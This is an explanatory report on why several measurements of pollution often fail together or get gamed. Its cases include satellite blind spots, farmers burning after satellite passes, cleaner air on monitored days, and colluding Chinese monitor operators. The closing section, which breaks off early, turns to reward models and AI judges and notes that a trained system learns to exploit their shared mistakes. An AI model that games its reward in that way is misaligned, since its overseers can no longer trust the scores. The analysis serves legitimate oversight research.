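Two satellites can also agree on an industry's emissions for this reason. In the Permian and Amu Darya regions, MethaneSAT and recent TROPOMI studies both attribute most of the methane from sources other than oil and gas to farming. Williams and colleagues explain that this reflects the inventories, which spread farm emissions over much larger areas than oil and gas emissions. Their agreement on this point mostly shows that the analysts of both satellites' data used similar maps of farms.

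### The loss of MethaneSAT

MethaneSAT stopped responding on 20 June 2025, after about 15 months in orbit. Its mission was supposed to last five years, according to Corporate Knights' *Requiem for a methane hunter*. The satellite communicated normally with a ground station in Svalbard but was silent less than an hour later, near the South Pole. Its operators tried to reach it nearly 400 times over 21 days. Images from orbit showed the spacecraft intact but facing the wrong way.

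MethaneSAT's operator investigated and concluded that a single event had disabled either the flight computer or the power system. The most likely causes were a failed circuit board, a faulty component at a connection between systems, or a thruster fault that sent too much current into other equipment. The investigators had no data from the satellite after the event, so they could not say which of the three was most likely.

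MethaneSAT mapped 45 oil and gas regions, but all of those checks depended on one spacecraft and ended on the day it failed. The maps already made are still valid, but the satellite can't repeat them to show whether emissions have changed. For example, it failed 18 months before the end-of-2026 deadline in New Mexico's gas-capture rule, so it can't measure the state's emissions when the deadline arrives. TROPOMI can still follow those emissions in less detail, and an aircraft version of MethaneSAT's instrument can cover selected areas.

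A second MethaneSAT would have protected against a random fault, such as one bad component, but might not have protected against a design flaw that both spacecraft shared. Investigators never found the root cause of MethaneSAT's failure, so an identical replacement would carry an unknown risk of failing the same way. GHGSat has 14 satellites and can keep working if it loses one, but its images cannot replace MethaneSAT's measurements of whole basins.

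### Would more of the same instruments help?

| Reason for missing emissions | Would more satellites of the same kind help? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| A large leak is off during the overpass | Yes, if its timing is random | Continuous monitors on site |
| Broken or passing cloud | Yes, with enough passes | Smaller pixels |
| The spacecraft fails | Yes, unless the copies share the fault | A different spacecraft, or aircraft |
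| Leaks are below the detection limit | Rarely | Area mappers, low-flying aircraft, ground surveys |
| Several plants share one reading | No | Finer pixels, inspections |
| Night or polar winter | No | Ground instruments, or lasers that supply their own light |
| Very bright or dark ground biases the reading | No | An instrument with different biases |
| Analysts use the same inventory | No | Measurements at a representative sample of sites |

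The first three failures depend partly on chance, so another satellite may detect what the first one missed. In the others, the next satellite has the same limitation as the last, so buying it mainly increases the number of instruments that give the same result.

More satellite observations do not always provide more information about emissions. In *Global methane inversions using TROPOMI & GOSAT*, Qu, Jacob and colleagues used 2019 observations from both instruments to estimate methane emissions worldwide. GOSAT had about a hundredth as many observations as TROPOMI but provided 1.5 times as much independent information about emissions. The researchers cite TROPOMI's biases over dark ground and errors in the modelled winds, which can affect many observations at once. If a thousand neighbouring pixels rely on the same wrong wind, they will all give the wrong emission rate, and averaging them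 will not reveal the error.

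## What happens when the measured party can influence the second measurement?

Blind spots and shared errors can arise even when everyone is honest, but polluters and officials can also influence an outside measurement on purpose, often without touching the instrument. For example, farmers can light a fire after the satellite has passed. To notice this, researchers have usually needed an additional measurement that the measured party could not influence in the same way.

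### Burning after the satellite has passed

Every autumn, farmers in Punjab, Haryana and other parts of northern India burn the stubble left after the rice harvest, and the smoke adds to the smog over Delhi. The authorities forbid the burning and count the fires mainly with polar-orbiting satellites, which pass over any given place at about the same times every day. The Week's *Satellites missing most farm fires in Punjab Haryana* (2025) reports an analysis by the Indian research organisation iFOREST, which found that the satellites in the official system observe India only between 10:30 am and 1:30 pm.

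That used to be a reasonable time to look. Hiren Jethva, an atmospheric scientist who has tracked the fires for about a decade, told NASA that farmers once lit most of them between 1 and 2 pm. Most now burn between 4 and 6 pm. In iFOREST's analysis, only 3% of Punjab's large farm fires in 2021 came after 3 pm, but in 2024 and 2025 over 90% did.

Geostationary satellites, which stay above the same region and can take images all day, exposed the change. Jethva used a South Korean one that collects data every 10 minutes. Scientists at the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) used a European one and compared it with VIIRS, a polar-orbiting instrument, according to The Tribune's *Farmers shift stubble-burning time to dodge satellite tracking*. Between 2020 and 2024, the VIIRS count fell by about 18,900 fires a year, while the geostationary count barely changed, rising by 43 a year.

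The area burnt in Punjab and Haryana has fallen much less than the official fire count. India's agricultural research council reported that fires in the two states fell by more than 90% in six years, according to Punjabi Jagran's *ਖੇਤਾਂ ’ਚ ਹੁਣ ਨਹੀਂ ਸੁਲਗ ਰਹੀ ਪਰਾਲੀ?* (2026). iFOREST mapped the burnt area with Sentinel-2, whose images show the scars that fires leave on fields. It fell by 37% in Punjab between 2022 and 2025, from 31,447 to about 20,000 square kilometres, and by 25% in Haryana between 2019 and 2025, The Week reports. iFOREST regards this as real progress, but 2022 was Punjab's peak year, which makes the fall there look larger. Jethva counted fewer fires in the two states in 2025 than in 2021, 2022 or 2023, but more than in 2019, 2020 or 2024.

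Later burning could account for most of the decline in the official fire count. As a rough calculation, suppose Punjab had 1,000 large fires in both 2021 and 2025, and the official satellites detected every fire before 3 pm and none afterwards. They would have counted 970 in 2021 and fewer than 100 in 2025, a fall of about 90% with no change in the number of fires. If the number of fires also fell by 37%, the count would drop by about 94%.

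Punjab's official count has since risen again, to 7,206 in 2026, 41% more than the year before (Hindustan Times, *Punjab logs highest number of farm fires with 41% hike*, 2026). *Punjab logs highest number of stubble burning cases* (Bajwa, 2026) reports that the air-quality commission is likely to review the state's deficiencies. The count may have risen because farmers burned more, or because some went back to burning at earlier hours. A map of burnt area could show which, but the count cannot. iFOREST has asked the government to publish burnt-area data.

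The ISRO scientists write that farmers burn later "to avoid detection". Satellite data can show when farmers burn but not why. In Haryana, most large fires have come after 3 pm since 2019. Avoidance is still the most likely explanation for Punjab, where nearly all the large fires moved out of the observation window within three years. Farmers can't avoid a geostationary satellite by waiting, because it is always overhead, and a burn scar remains visible after the fire is out. But geostationary satellites orbit at about 36,000 km and have large pixels, so they may miss small fires.

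### Cleaner air on monitored days

American local governments could know in advance when official monitors would measure airborne particles, because EPA publishes the dates before each year begins. Many of these monitors don't run every day, since staff have to collect the filters and analyse them in a laboratory. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of the monitors ran one day in six. By an older EPA estimate, that schedule cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring.

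*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used daily haze measurements from a NASA satellite to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days. In the areas around 1,193 sites with monitors that run one day in six, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another. EPA's six-day schedule rotates through every day of the week, so the working week can't explain the gap, and there is no reason to expect the weather to follow that schedule.

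Zou then looked at places where nobody had a reason to clean up specifically on the six-day schedule. There was no gap around sites with daily monitoring, or around more than 800 monitors of toxic pollutants that mostly follow the six-day calendar but have no legal limit. At 490 sites where one-in-six-day monitoring ended, the gap had been 2.1%, and it closed afterwards even though the calendar continued. Pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and changed little on the others, which suggests that somebody had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than postponing it to later ones.

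The 1.6% gap is small, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. But it rose above 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and it nearly disappeared when the air had been clean.

Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. When they expect bad air, they can issue warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. These warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. By Zou's estimate, this affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it cannot explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and may find it easy to cut production for a day.

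None of this has to be illegal, and every monitor reading may be true. The satellite revealed the pattern because it also measured the air on unmonitored days. Its timetable is just as predictable, since it passes at about 10:30 every morning. But no county's legal status depended on the satellite's readings, so nobody had a reason to make the air cleaner at that time. The satellites that count India's fires also pass at regular times, and farmers had a reason to learn those times because the authorities used the counts.

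More frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites monitored every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Random dates would remove the advance notice, but EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because a random one would cost more to administer.

### Flares inside a cylinder

Oil and gas companies burn off gas they don't capture for sale, which is called flaring. Satellites find flares by their heat. At night, the VIIRS instrument measures infrared light at several wavelengths, and analysts use these readings to work out the flame's temperature and size, and from those the heat it gives off. They convert the heat into a volume of gas with a formula calibrated on 36 test flares of known flow, according to the World Bank's *Updating the Global Gas Flaring Tracker and Data Methodology* (2026). The smallest flare they can reliably detect burns about 8,000 cubic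 metres of gas a day.

An enclosed combustor burns gas inside a metal cylinder, where VIIRS can't detect the flame. In *Global gas flaring volumes may be underestimated*, Seymour, Xie and Kang (2025) compared satellite estimates for western Canada with operators' reports from 2012 to 2023. Operators reported about 2.3 times as much flaring as the satellite showed. The two totals agreed within about 8% for flares that VIIRS detected, so most of the gap came from flares it missed. These were mainly small or medium flares that burned less than about 350 cubic metres an hour, a rate close to the World Bank's detection limit.

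For every 100 cubic metres of gas that operators reported flaring, the satellite estimate was about 43. Enclosed combustors burned about 17 of the missing 57, or roughly 30% of the gap. The World Bank's analysts now combine three satellites that carry VIIRS, and their new method finds twice as many flares, but none of the three can detect an enclosed flame.

In this case, the operators' own reports showed gas that the satellites had missed. Operators control those reports, so this check works only where companies report honestly. That these Canadian companies declared the gas is evidence that they weren't hiding it. In a country that relied on satellites alone, the same equipment would make flaring appear to fall.

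The industry uses enclosed combustors because they burn gas more completely, since the cylinder shields the flame from the wind. *Clean Combustion Technology Showdown*, from the Canadian oil-industry research body PTAC, reports field tests in which three installations destroyed 98–100% of the methane. The combustors can also disturb nearby residents less. PTAC's *Validation of Reduced Spacing from Residences for Enclosed Combustors* (2024) reports that a tested unit emitted no measurable light and made less noise than the equipment already on site.

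Earthworks, an American campaign group, argues that the design conveniently hides flaring from the public and helps companies claim that they have ended it. It is disputed whether any company chose the design for that reason. Neither Earthworks nor Seymour and colleagues offer direct evidence that anyone wanted to evade a satellite, and the benefits the industry describes would be reason enough to use the design.

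The missing flame still matters because some combustors work badly. Wyoming requires combustors to destroy at least 98% of organic vapours. When state and federal regulators put portable analysers into the exhausts of combustors there, they found that the combustors destroyed between 22% and 99% of the hydrocarbons, according to Wyoming DEQ's *DEQ continues to lead the way in finding and reducing emissions* (2021). If a combustor receives 100 kg/h of methane and destroys 98%, it releases 2 kg/h. At 22%, it releases 78 kg/h. A good imaging satellite can reliably detect only releases of roughly 100 kg/h or more, so it might miss this methane, and a satellite that looks for flames would miss the flame.

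A camera or analyser near the exhaust can detect the unburnt gas. Earthworks films oil and gas sites with infrared cameras that make hydrocarbons visible, and attributed 98 of the 352 emission events it recorded in Colorado from 2022 to 2024 to enclosed combustors. The camera records gas that has already left the cylinder, and the operator doesn't control the camera. But Earthworks acknowledges that its videos can't show how much gas escapes. An analyser can help estimate the amount, but somebody has to get onto the site to use it, so an operator that knew about a visit could adjust the equipment beforehand. The test that regulations require is "both costly and complex", according to EPA's *OTM 52 Method for Determination of Combustion Efficiency from Enclosed Combustors* (2023). The simpler analysers would allow more frequent spot checks, and in Wyoming the companies used the analysers'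 live readings to improve the combustors.

### Water and gauze at the monitor

Chinese officials have also interfered with the air that reaches a monitor, which automating the monitor does not prevent. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) cites environment ministry reports that spraying water near the sensors was a common tactic. The droplets carry particles out of the air. The paper includes a photograph of a mist cannon spraying above one station.

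In Xi'an, the employees caught tampering with automated monitors in 2016 had stuffed the samplers with cotton or gauze, which filtered out particles before the instrument could measure them. When the readings became "too low", they sometimes removed the material, then put it back when pollution rose. This may have helped the stations avoid an alert for readings that differed from those of neighbouring stations.

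An inspector can expose this kind of tampering by opening the sampler and finding gauze, even if the readings look normal. Satellites are a less precise check on a single station, but their readings are harder to manipulate. Gauze in a sampler has no effect on them, and a mist cannon clears the air around one sampler, while a satellite measures haze over a much larger area.

### Contracts for the firm that runs the monitor

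China's central government responded to such interference by taking control of the stations away from the cities, at least on paper. In October 2015 it invited companies to bid to operate nearly all of its roughly 1,500 national monitoring stations, and six firms won contracts for 2016 to 2018. To prevent collusion, the central government paid the firms itself, spread each firm's cities over several provinces, and gave no firm stations in its home city.

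But the firms sold other monitoring equipment and services, and the cities were free to buy them. Fisman and colleagues collected 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus signed with the six firms between 2015 and 2018, generally for extra monitoring stations in industrial zones and less urban areas. They then compared each city's dealings with its own operator and with the other five firms, before and after the reform. Leaving out some adjustments for trends, the model is:

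contract = β × (own operator × after 2015) + usual level for that city and firm + changes common to the city or the firm that year + error

The outcome is 1 if the city and the firm signed a contract in a given quarter, and 0 otherwise. β, the extra increase in the chance of a contract when the firm also ran the city's monitors, was 16.6 percentage points per quarter. The average chance before the reform was 12.5%.

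These figures cover only pairs of cities and firms that signed at least one contract during the four years. Across all possible pairs, the chance of a contract rose by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 0.9%. This increase is much smaller in absolute terms but equally large in proportion, with the chance more than doubling in both cases.

The increase came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger at the national congress of March 2018, and so still eligible for promotion. There was no such increase in cities with older secretaries, who had less to gain from good readings.

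After a city signed its first contract with its operator, the reported air quality improved, but the satellite-based figure stayed the same:

| Measurement | Change after the contract, in log points (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Reported PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometres) | −0.056 (0.018) |
| Reported PM10 | −0.042 (0.017) |
| Reported overall air quality index | −0.033 (0.014) |
| Satellite-based PM2.5 | +0.001 (0.016) |

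Reported PM2.5 fell by about 5%. The satellite estimate, plus or minus two standard errors, ranges from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 3%, so a real fall of 5% is unlikely. Reported PM2.5 showed no particular trend in the months before the contract and dropped immediately after it. If the firms had been inflating readings to extort contracts from cities, reported PM2.5 should have risen before the contract.

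The main satellite figure comes from a NASA dataset that combines satellite observations with an atmospheric model, in grid cells roughly 55 km wide. Cells that large could miss a real clean-up close to a station. Fisman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using satellite haze measurements at 1 km resolution, averaged within 5 and 10 km of each station, and again found no change. They rejected another detailed map of PM2.5 because it was built partly from the ground stations' own readings. If an operator had lowered those readings, the map could have shown cleaner air too, and the city would have influenced the second measurement through the first.

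How the firms might have lowered the readings is uncertain, but the effect of rain is one clue. Rain removes particles from the air, and reported PM2.5 was normally 1.8% lower when rainfall was one standard deviation above average. After a contract, this effect disappeared (−0.018 + 0.021 = +0.003). For PM10 and the overall index, it shrank by about 39% and 31%. Rain will lower a monitor's readings less if somebody is already spraying water around it. The weaker effect therefore fits the reports of mist cannons but doesn't prove that the operators used them.

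The contracts may also have affected which polluters the cities punished. A plant's chance of receiving an air-pollution penalty in a given quarter fell by about 0.9 percentage points if it was within 15 km of a monitoring station and rose by 1.3 points if it was 30–45 km away. This is a relative drop of 2.2 points for the nearby plants, compared with an average chance of 2.9%. Plants near monitors tend to be larger and dirtier, so the shift favoured the bigger polluters. Penalties for water, noise and other kinds of pollution showed no similar change.

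Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65–130% of the reform's improvement in air quality in cities with these contracts. This is a rough figure. Among the cities that had been more polluted to begin with, satellite-based PM2.5 improved by about 0.56 micrograms per cubic metre less by late 2018 where the city had such a contract. For the size of the improvement, they borrowed an earlier study's estimate that China's real-time monitoring programme had reduced PM2.5 by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms:

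0.56 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 65%, and 0.56 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 130%

The calculation therefore applies to the dirtier cities and measures their loss against the gain from a different, earlier reform. It is good evidence that the damage could be large compared with what monitoring achieves, but it does not show that the outsourcing itself made the air worse. (A difference of 0.56 micrograms is only about 1% of typical levels in Chinese cities at the time, so it would not have shown up in the comparison around the contract date.)

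The study has no document or confession that proves a deal, and the cities chose when to sign. They may have preferred to buy from a firm they already knew. That preference could explain the contracts, but familiarity would probably have grown gradually, whereas contracts jumped as soon as the reform began. The preference also cannot explain why reported pollution fell after a city signed a contract while the satellite figures did not.

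Neither the cities nor the six firms could influence the satellite data, because they didn't operate the satellites and had no business to offer the people who did, although a government can still stop using satellite data that it dislikes. The cities did have business to offer the firms that ran the monitoring stations, because the rules covered who paid for the monitoring but not what else the cities could buy. The central government could have banned the firms from selling anything to cities whose air they monitored. Fisman and colleagues suggest it may have avoided this because a ban could have discouraged companies from bidding.

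## How many measurements are enough, and how independent must they be?

A regulator who already has a plant's own figures must decide whether another measurement is worth paying for, and how much to trust the two if they agree. Economists, statisticians and engineers have worked out much of the answer, mostly for other problems, such as repair contracts and missile defence.

### When a further signal is worth using

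Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who can see a result but not the effort behind it. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. The owner can pay the repairman by running time, but even a well-kept machine sometimes breaks early, and the repairman dislikes bearing that risk. The best contract is therefore a compromise, and in Holmstrom's numerical version the repairman makes half the effort the owner could obtain by watching the work.

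Suppose the owner can also find out which part failed. If the repairman wasn't responsible for that part, the breakdown is weaker evidence of neglect, so the best contract pays him more for the same running time.

In general, let x be the result, y the extra signal and a the agent's conduct. The extra signal is worthless if the probability of seeing x and y together can be split like this:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

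Conduct appears only in h, which doesn't contain y, so once the employer knows x, y adds no information about a. Holmstrom proved that if the probability can't be split this way, some contract using y leaves both sides better off, however noisy y is, as long as y costs nothing to obtain. Even a very noisy signal helps because the employer can give it a small weight, which improves the incentive while adding almost no risk.

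For a power plant, a stack reading converted into other units fails this test. So does a satellite estimate that starts from the plant's own report and stays there because cloud blocked the satellite's view. Wind direction passes when it accompanies an ambient reading. The plant can't affect the wind, but the wind's direction helps a regulator judge whether the plant caused the pollution.

The extra check need not happen every time. Holmstrom notes that an employer can save money by checking at random, or only after a bad result. Checking only after a bad result suits failures that are easy to see, such as a stopped machine, but it suits emissions less well. A plant that falsifies its data reports good results, so a regulator who checked only bad results would miss it.

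Holmstrom's principle doesn't establish how much a signal is worth, which may be less than it costs. The proof also assumes that the employer needs to deter only small departures from the desired effort. A signal might reveal a little slacking but be useless against the large departure that tempts the worker. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* drops this assumption and finds that a signal still has value, in all but exceptional cases, if it is informative in a stronger sense that accounts for large departures.

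The more serious problem for a regulator is that a signal can stop being informative once people know the regulator relies on it. Early-afternoon satellite passes tracked Punjab's fires well until farmers began burning later in the day.

### What a second flag adds

The value of a check depends on how often it is wrong and on whether its mistakes repeat those of an earlier check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants cheat, and a satellite check flags 80% of the cheats and 15% of the honest plants. It flags 80 cheats and 135 honest plants, so a flagged plant has a 37% chance (80 ÷ 215) of being a cheat. The chance is this low, even though the check is fairly accurate, because there are nine times as many honest plants as cheats.

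The regulator then runs a second check of the same accuracy on the 215 flagged plants. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it flags 64 of the 80 cheats and about 20 of the 135 honest plants. A plant flagged both times then has a 76% chance of being a cheat.

If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes, it flags the same 215 plants and the chance stays at 37%. This could happen if a second team ran the same software on the same images with the same wind data.

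Most real checks fall in between. Suppose the second check flags 85% of the cheats that the first one caught, but also half of the honest plants that the first one wrongly flagged, because both used a poor wind estimate. A plant flagged by both checks then has a 50% chance of being a cheat.

For the two checks to have independent errors, a false flag from one must not make a false flag from the other more likely among honest plants. The same applies to missed violations among cheats. Across all plants, the checks should still agree more often than chance, because both respond to cheating.

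A clean second result is also informative. If the checks' errors are independent, a plant that one check flags and the other clears has a 12% chance of being a cheat, barely above the 10% chance before either check.

The regulator also has to choose how many flags to act on. If it requires two flags, it catches 64 of the 100 cheats and wrongly accuses about 20 honest plants. If it acts on either flag alone, it catches 96 but wrongly accuses about 250. Independent errors make both rules more useful, but they don't remove the trade-off.

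### A floor that more channels cannot lower

If each channel independently misses 20% of cheats, three channels would all miss 0.8% of them (0.2³), and ten would all miss about one in ten million.

A common-cause failure, in which a single event or flaw makes several channels fail together, changes this. Suppose each channel still misses 20% of cheats, but a tenth of those misses have a cause that affects every channel, such as persistent cloud. That cause hides 2% of the cheats from all of them. Among the other 98%, each channel independently misses 18.4%, which keeps its overall rate at 20%. The share that escapes n channels is:

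0.02 + 0.98 × 0.184ⁿ

| Channels | All misses independent | A tenth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.02% |
| Any larger number | towards 0% | never below 2% |

With three channels, the shared cause already accounts for most missed cheats. If the regulator could halve the shared part, from a tenth of each channel's misses to a twentieth, three channels would miss 1.7% of cheats, which is less than any number of channels would miss with the original shared cause. After the first few channels, money is therefore better spent on a channel that works differently, such as a ground instrument that doesn't need a clear sky.

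Nuclear engineers estimate the shared part from records of equipment failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe the method used for American power stations, which calculates the fraction of failure events in which a given number of redundant components fail from the same cause. When motor-driven pumps fail to start, two fail together in about 1.1% of events. The fraction rises to 3.5% for environmental causes, which include debris and extreme temperatures. So the shared part depends on the kind of fault, and a single average can understate it for the faults that matter most in a particular place.

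These estimates are getting harder to make, because the number of common-cause events in the database fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. The problem is worse for falsified emissions. Operators find out that two pumps have failed when they try to start them, but a false report that every channel misses goes unrecorded. A regulator therefore usually can't count these missed reports, although their number is the most important one in the calculation.

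### Programs that failed together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed with software that separate teams can make the same mistakes without communicating. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the output is chosen by vote. They calculated the benefit by assuming that programs written separately would fail independently.

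Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system, a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

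Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two of the cases, eight programs failed together.

One pair of programs shows how strongly failures could be correlated. In a million cases, the one from Virginia failed 2,297 times and the one from California failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with the two or so we would expect if their failures had been independent.

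About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle between the lines from one point to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get the same parts wrong.

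Programs' failures are not independent when the same cases are hard for all of them. Suppose that 1% of cases are hard, and that each program fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all cases. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one case in a million, but they actually do so on one in 10,000. Cloudy regions and dark ground are hard cases for satellites.

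Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the results concerned one problem. They concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

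Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't justify assuming programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion runs. An experimenter would need many times that number of runs to check this.

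N-version programming used to be expensive, since N versions of a program cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply. But the versions may still share mistakes, especially if the same model writes them all.

### When somebody controls some of the channels

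The errors considered so far have been accidental. A hostile party that controls some of the channels can choose the errors that do the most damage, so a probability such as 20% no longer describes them. The useful question is then how many channels the party controls.

Suppose a plant controls at most q of the channels that measure its emissions, and the others report the exact figure. With q + 1 channels, the plant can't control them all, so if it makes some report a false figure, the channels will disagree and the regulator will know that something is wrong. But the regulator won't know which figure to believe. With 2q + 1 channels, at least q + 1 report the exact figure, so the figure that most channels give is correct.

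With only 2q channels, the regulator may be unable to determine the true emissions. If two of four channels read 100 tonnes and the other two read 50, the plant could be emitting 100 and controlling the second pair, or emitting 50 while somebody else inflates the first pair.

These thresholds assume that every channel measures everything the regulator wants to know. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, give a condition that doesn't. They consider a physical system, such as a power grid, whose state changes in a known way and which a set of sensors measures repeatedly:

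readings = C × state + attack

C describes how each sensor responds to the state. The attack is zero for uncompromised sensors and can be any number for compromised ones. The operator can recover the true state despite q compromised sensors exactly when, for every pair of different states, more than 2q sensors would give different readings at some point during the observations. To notice an attack, it is enough that more than q sensors would do so for every pair.

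Suppose three satellites measure a plant by day and two ground instruments measure it day and night. All five instruments respond to daytime emissions, so the regulator can recover the true daytime rate even if an adversary controls two of them. Only the two ground instruments respond to night-time emissions. If one reads 10 tonnes per hour at night and the other reads zero, the regulator knows one is wrong but not which. The satellite data are consistent with both readings, and adding ten more daytime satellites would not help.

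Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach the best possible limit, just under half of the sensors. "Almost all" assumes that the numbers in the model are chosen at random, but a blind spot puts exact zeros into C, so a real monitoring network may well be an exception. Observing for longer can help at first, because a change that one sensor misses may later affect something it does measure. If n numbers describe the system, the gain stops after n rounds of readings.

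Real channels are also noisy, which makes tampering harder to detect. If untampered instruments often disagree by 30%, a plant can lower one reading by 20% without creating a suspicious discrepancy.

We should also count the channels a party can control, regardless of how many separate instruments or owners there appear to be. If the city can influence a contractor that runs five monitoring stations, q may be five, but five satellite estimates from a provider the city can't influence add nothing to q.

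### Average, median or minimum?

Regulators and engineers often need a single score, so they must combine the channels. Suppose an agent has achieved nothing and should score zero, but it can inflate three channels by 10, 2 and 0 points. The average is then 4, the median is 2 and the minimum is 0.

The average is the easiest to exploit, because an agent that can add 30 points to one channel gains 10 points overall, and there is no limit if the channel itself has none. The median ignores a single extreme reading. But if the agent learns to inflate the second channel by 10 as well, the median jumps from 2 to 10, while the average rises only to 6.7. The minimum stays at zero until the agent can inflate all three channels, and then rises only as far as the least inflated one. (When a lower figure is better, as with emissions, the equivalent of the minimum is the highest reading.)

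When all the sensors measure the same single number, the method that Fawzi and colleagues propose for hostile sensors gives the median. The ideal method would find the smallest set of attacked sensors that could explain the readings, but this can take far too long to compute. Their method instead minimises the total size of the discrepancies, which is faster.

Using the lowest reading as the reward protects best against inflation, but it penalises honest agents. With three channels whose errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest reading is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the truth. If each channel has a standard deviation of 10 points, an honest agent that deserves 100 points will get about 91.5 on average.

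| Rule for three channels | Score when inflation is 10, 2 and 0 | Average error for an honest agent | Spread around that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 0 | 0.58 standard deviations |
| Median | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Minimum | 0 | −0.85 standard deviations | 0.75 |

The penalty grows with the number of channels, to 1.16 standard deviations with five and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks if the channels share errors and disappears if they always give the same reading, so a small penalty can mean that the extra channels add little.

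If all agents face the same noise, the designer can add 0.85 standard deviations back to every score. This is harder when some channels are much noisier than others. With standard deviations of 1, 1 and 10, the minimum averages about 4.3 below the truth, almost entirely because of the noisiest channel. A regulator who applied this rule to a precise stack monitor and a rough satellite estimate would mostly reward plants for lucky satellite errors. The regulator would do better to act on the satellite estimate only when it differs from the monitor by more than the satellite's usual error.

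### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

To apply any of these rules, a regulator needs some idea of how large the errors are. With two channels, the regulator can measure how much they disagree but not how much each contributes to the disagreement. Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2012), in *Triple collocation*, warn that people often attribute all of it to the system they are testing and treat the other as free of error.

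Triple collocation solves this with a third channel. Stoffelen introduced the method in 1998 to compare ocean winds from buoys, a satellite instrument and a weather model, and scientists now use it for many other quantities. When two channels have unrelated errors, the variance of the difference between them (its average squared size, after removing any constant offset) is the sum of their error variances. Three channels give three such differences, which is enough to solve for three unknowns. For channel A:

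error variance of A = (V_AB + V_AC − V_BC) ÷ 2

The error variance of A can be calculated without knowing the true value being measured. It is (V_AB + V_AC − V_BC) ÷ 2, where V_AB is the variance of the difference between A and B, and so on. Suppose the differences have variances of 5 for A and B, 10 for A and C, and 13 for B and C. The error variance of A is then (5 + 10 − 13) ÷ 2 = 1. The same calculation gives 4 for B and 9 for C, so their typical errors are 1, 2 and 3 units.

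The method fails if two channels share errors. Suppose that B and C still have typical errors of 2 and 3, but now use the same weather data, so their errors have a correlation of two-thirds. The variance of the difference between them falls from 13 to 5, and the formula now gives error variances of 5 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. B appears perfect, and A appears no better than C, even though A is the best of the three. A regulator who trusted this result would discard the only channel with independent errors.

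Caires and Sterl (2003), working with ocean data, point out that when two systems have dependent errors, the problem can be solved only if we already know how strongly those errors vary together. Adding channels doesn't remove this requirement. Five sensors that always make the same error agree with each other as completely as five perfect ones. With three channels, there are six unknowns (three error variances and three relationships between errors) but only three equations. With five, there are 15 unknowns and ten equations. Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues (2012), in *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization*, prove that the shortfall always equals the number of channels.

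The usual method also assumes that errors don't depend on the true value, which is unlikely when somebody is cheating. A plant has no reason to falsify a reading that is already below the limit, and Chinese cities with dirtier air tended to underreport more.

Triple collocation can fail to detect consistent underreporting, because it uses one channel as a reference and rescales the others to match it. If a plant always reports exactly 70% of its emissions and the analyst chooses its monitor as the reference, the analyst will scale the satellite data down by 30% and find no error in the monitor. The method is therefore useful for measuring random scatter among channels believed to be honest, but unsuitable for testing whether they are.

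Detecting an error that every channel shares requires knowing the true value in at least some cases. The organisers of the Arizona methane test knew the true values, so they could have found a fault common to all fifteen teams even if every team had submitted the same number.

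## Do several reward models or AI judges catch what one misses?

Several reward models or AI judges usually do better than one, but by much less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If an answer scores well because of a shared mistake, the system being trained will learn to give more answers like it. Satellite checks mostly don't have this problem.

### What happens when a system optimises a reward model

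People can't rate every answer a language model gives during training, so engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. They ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. It can then score millions of new answers.

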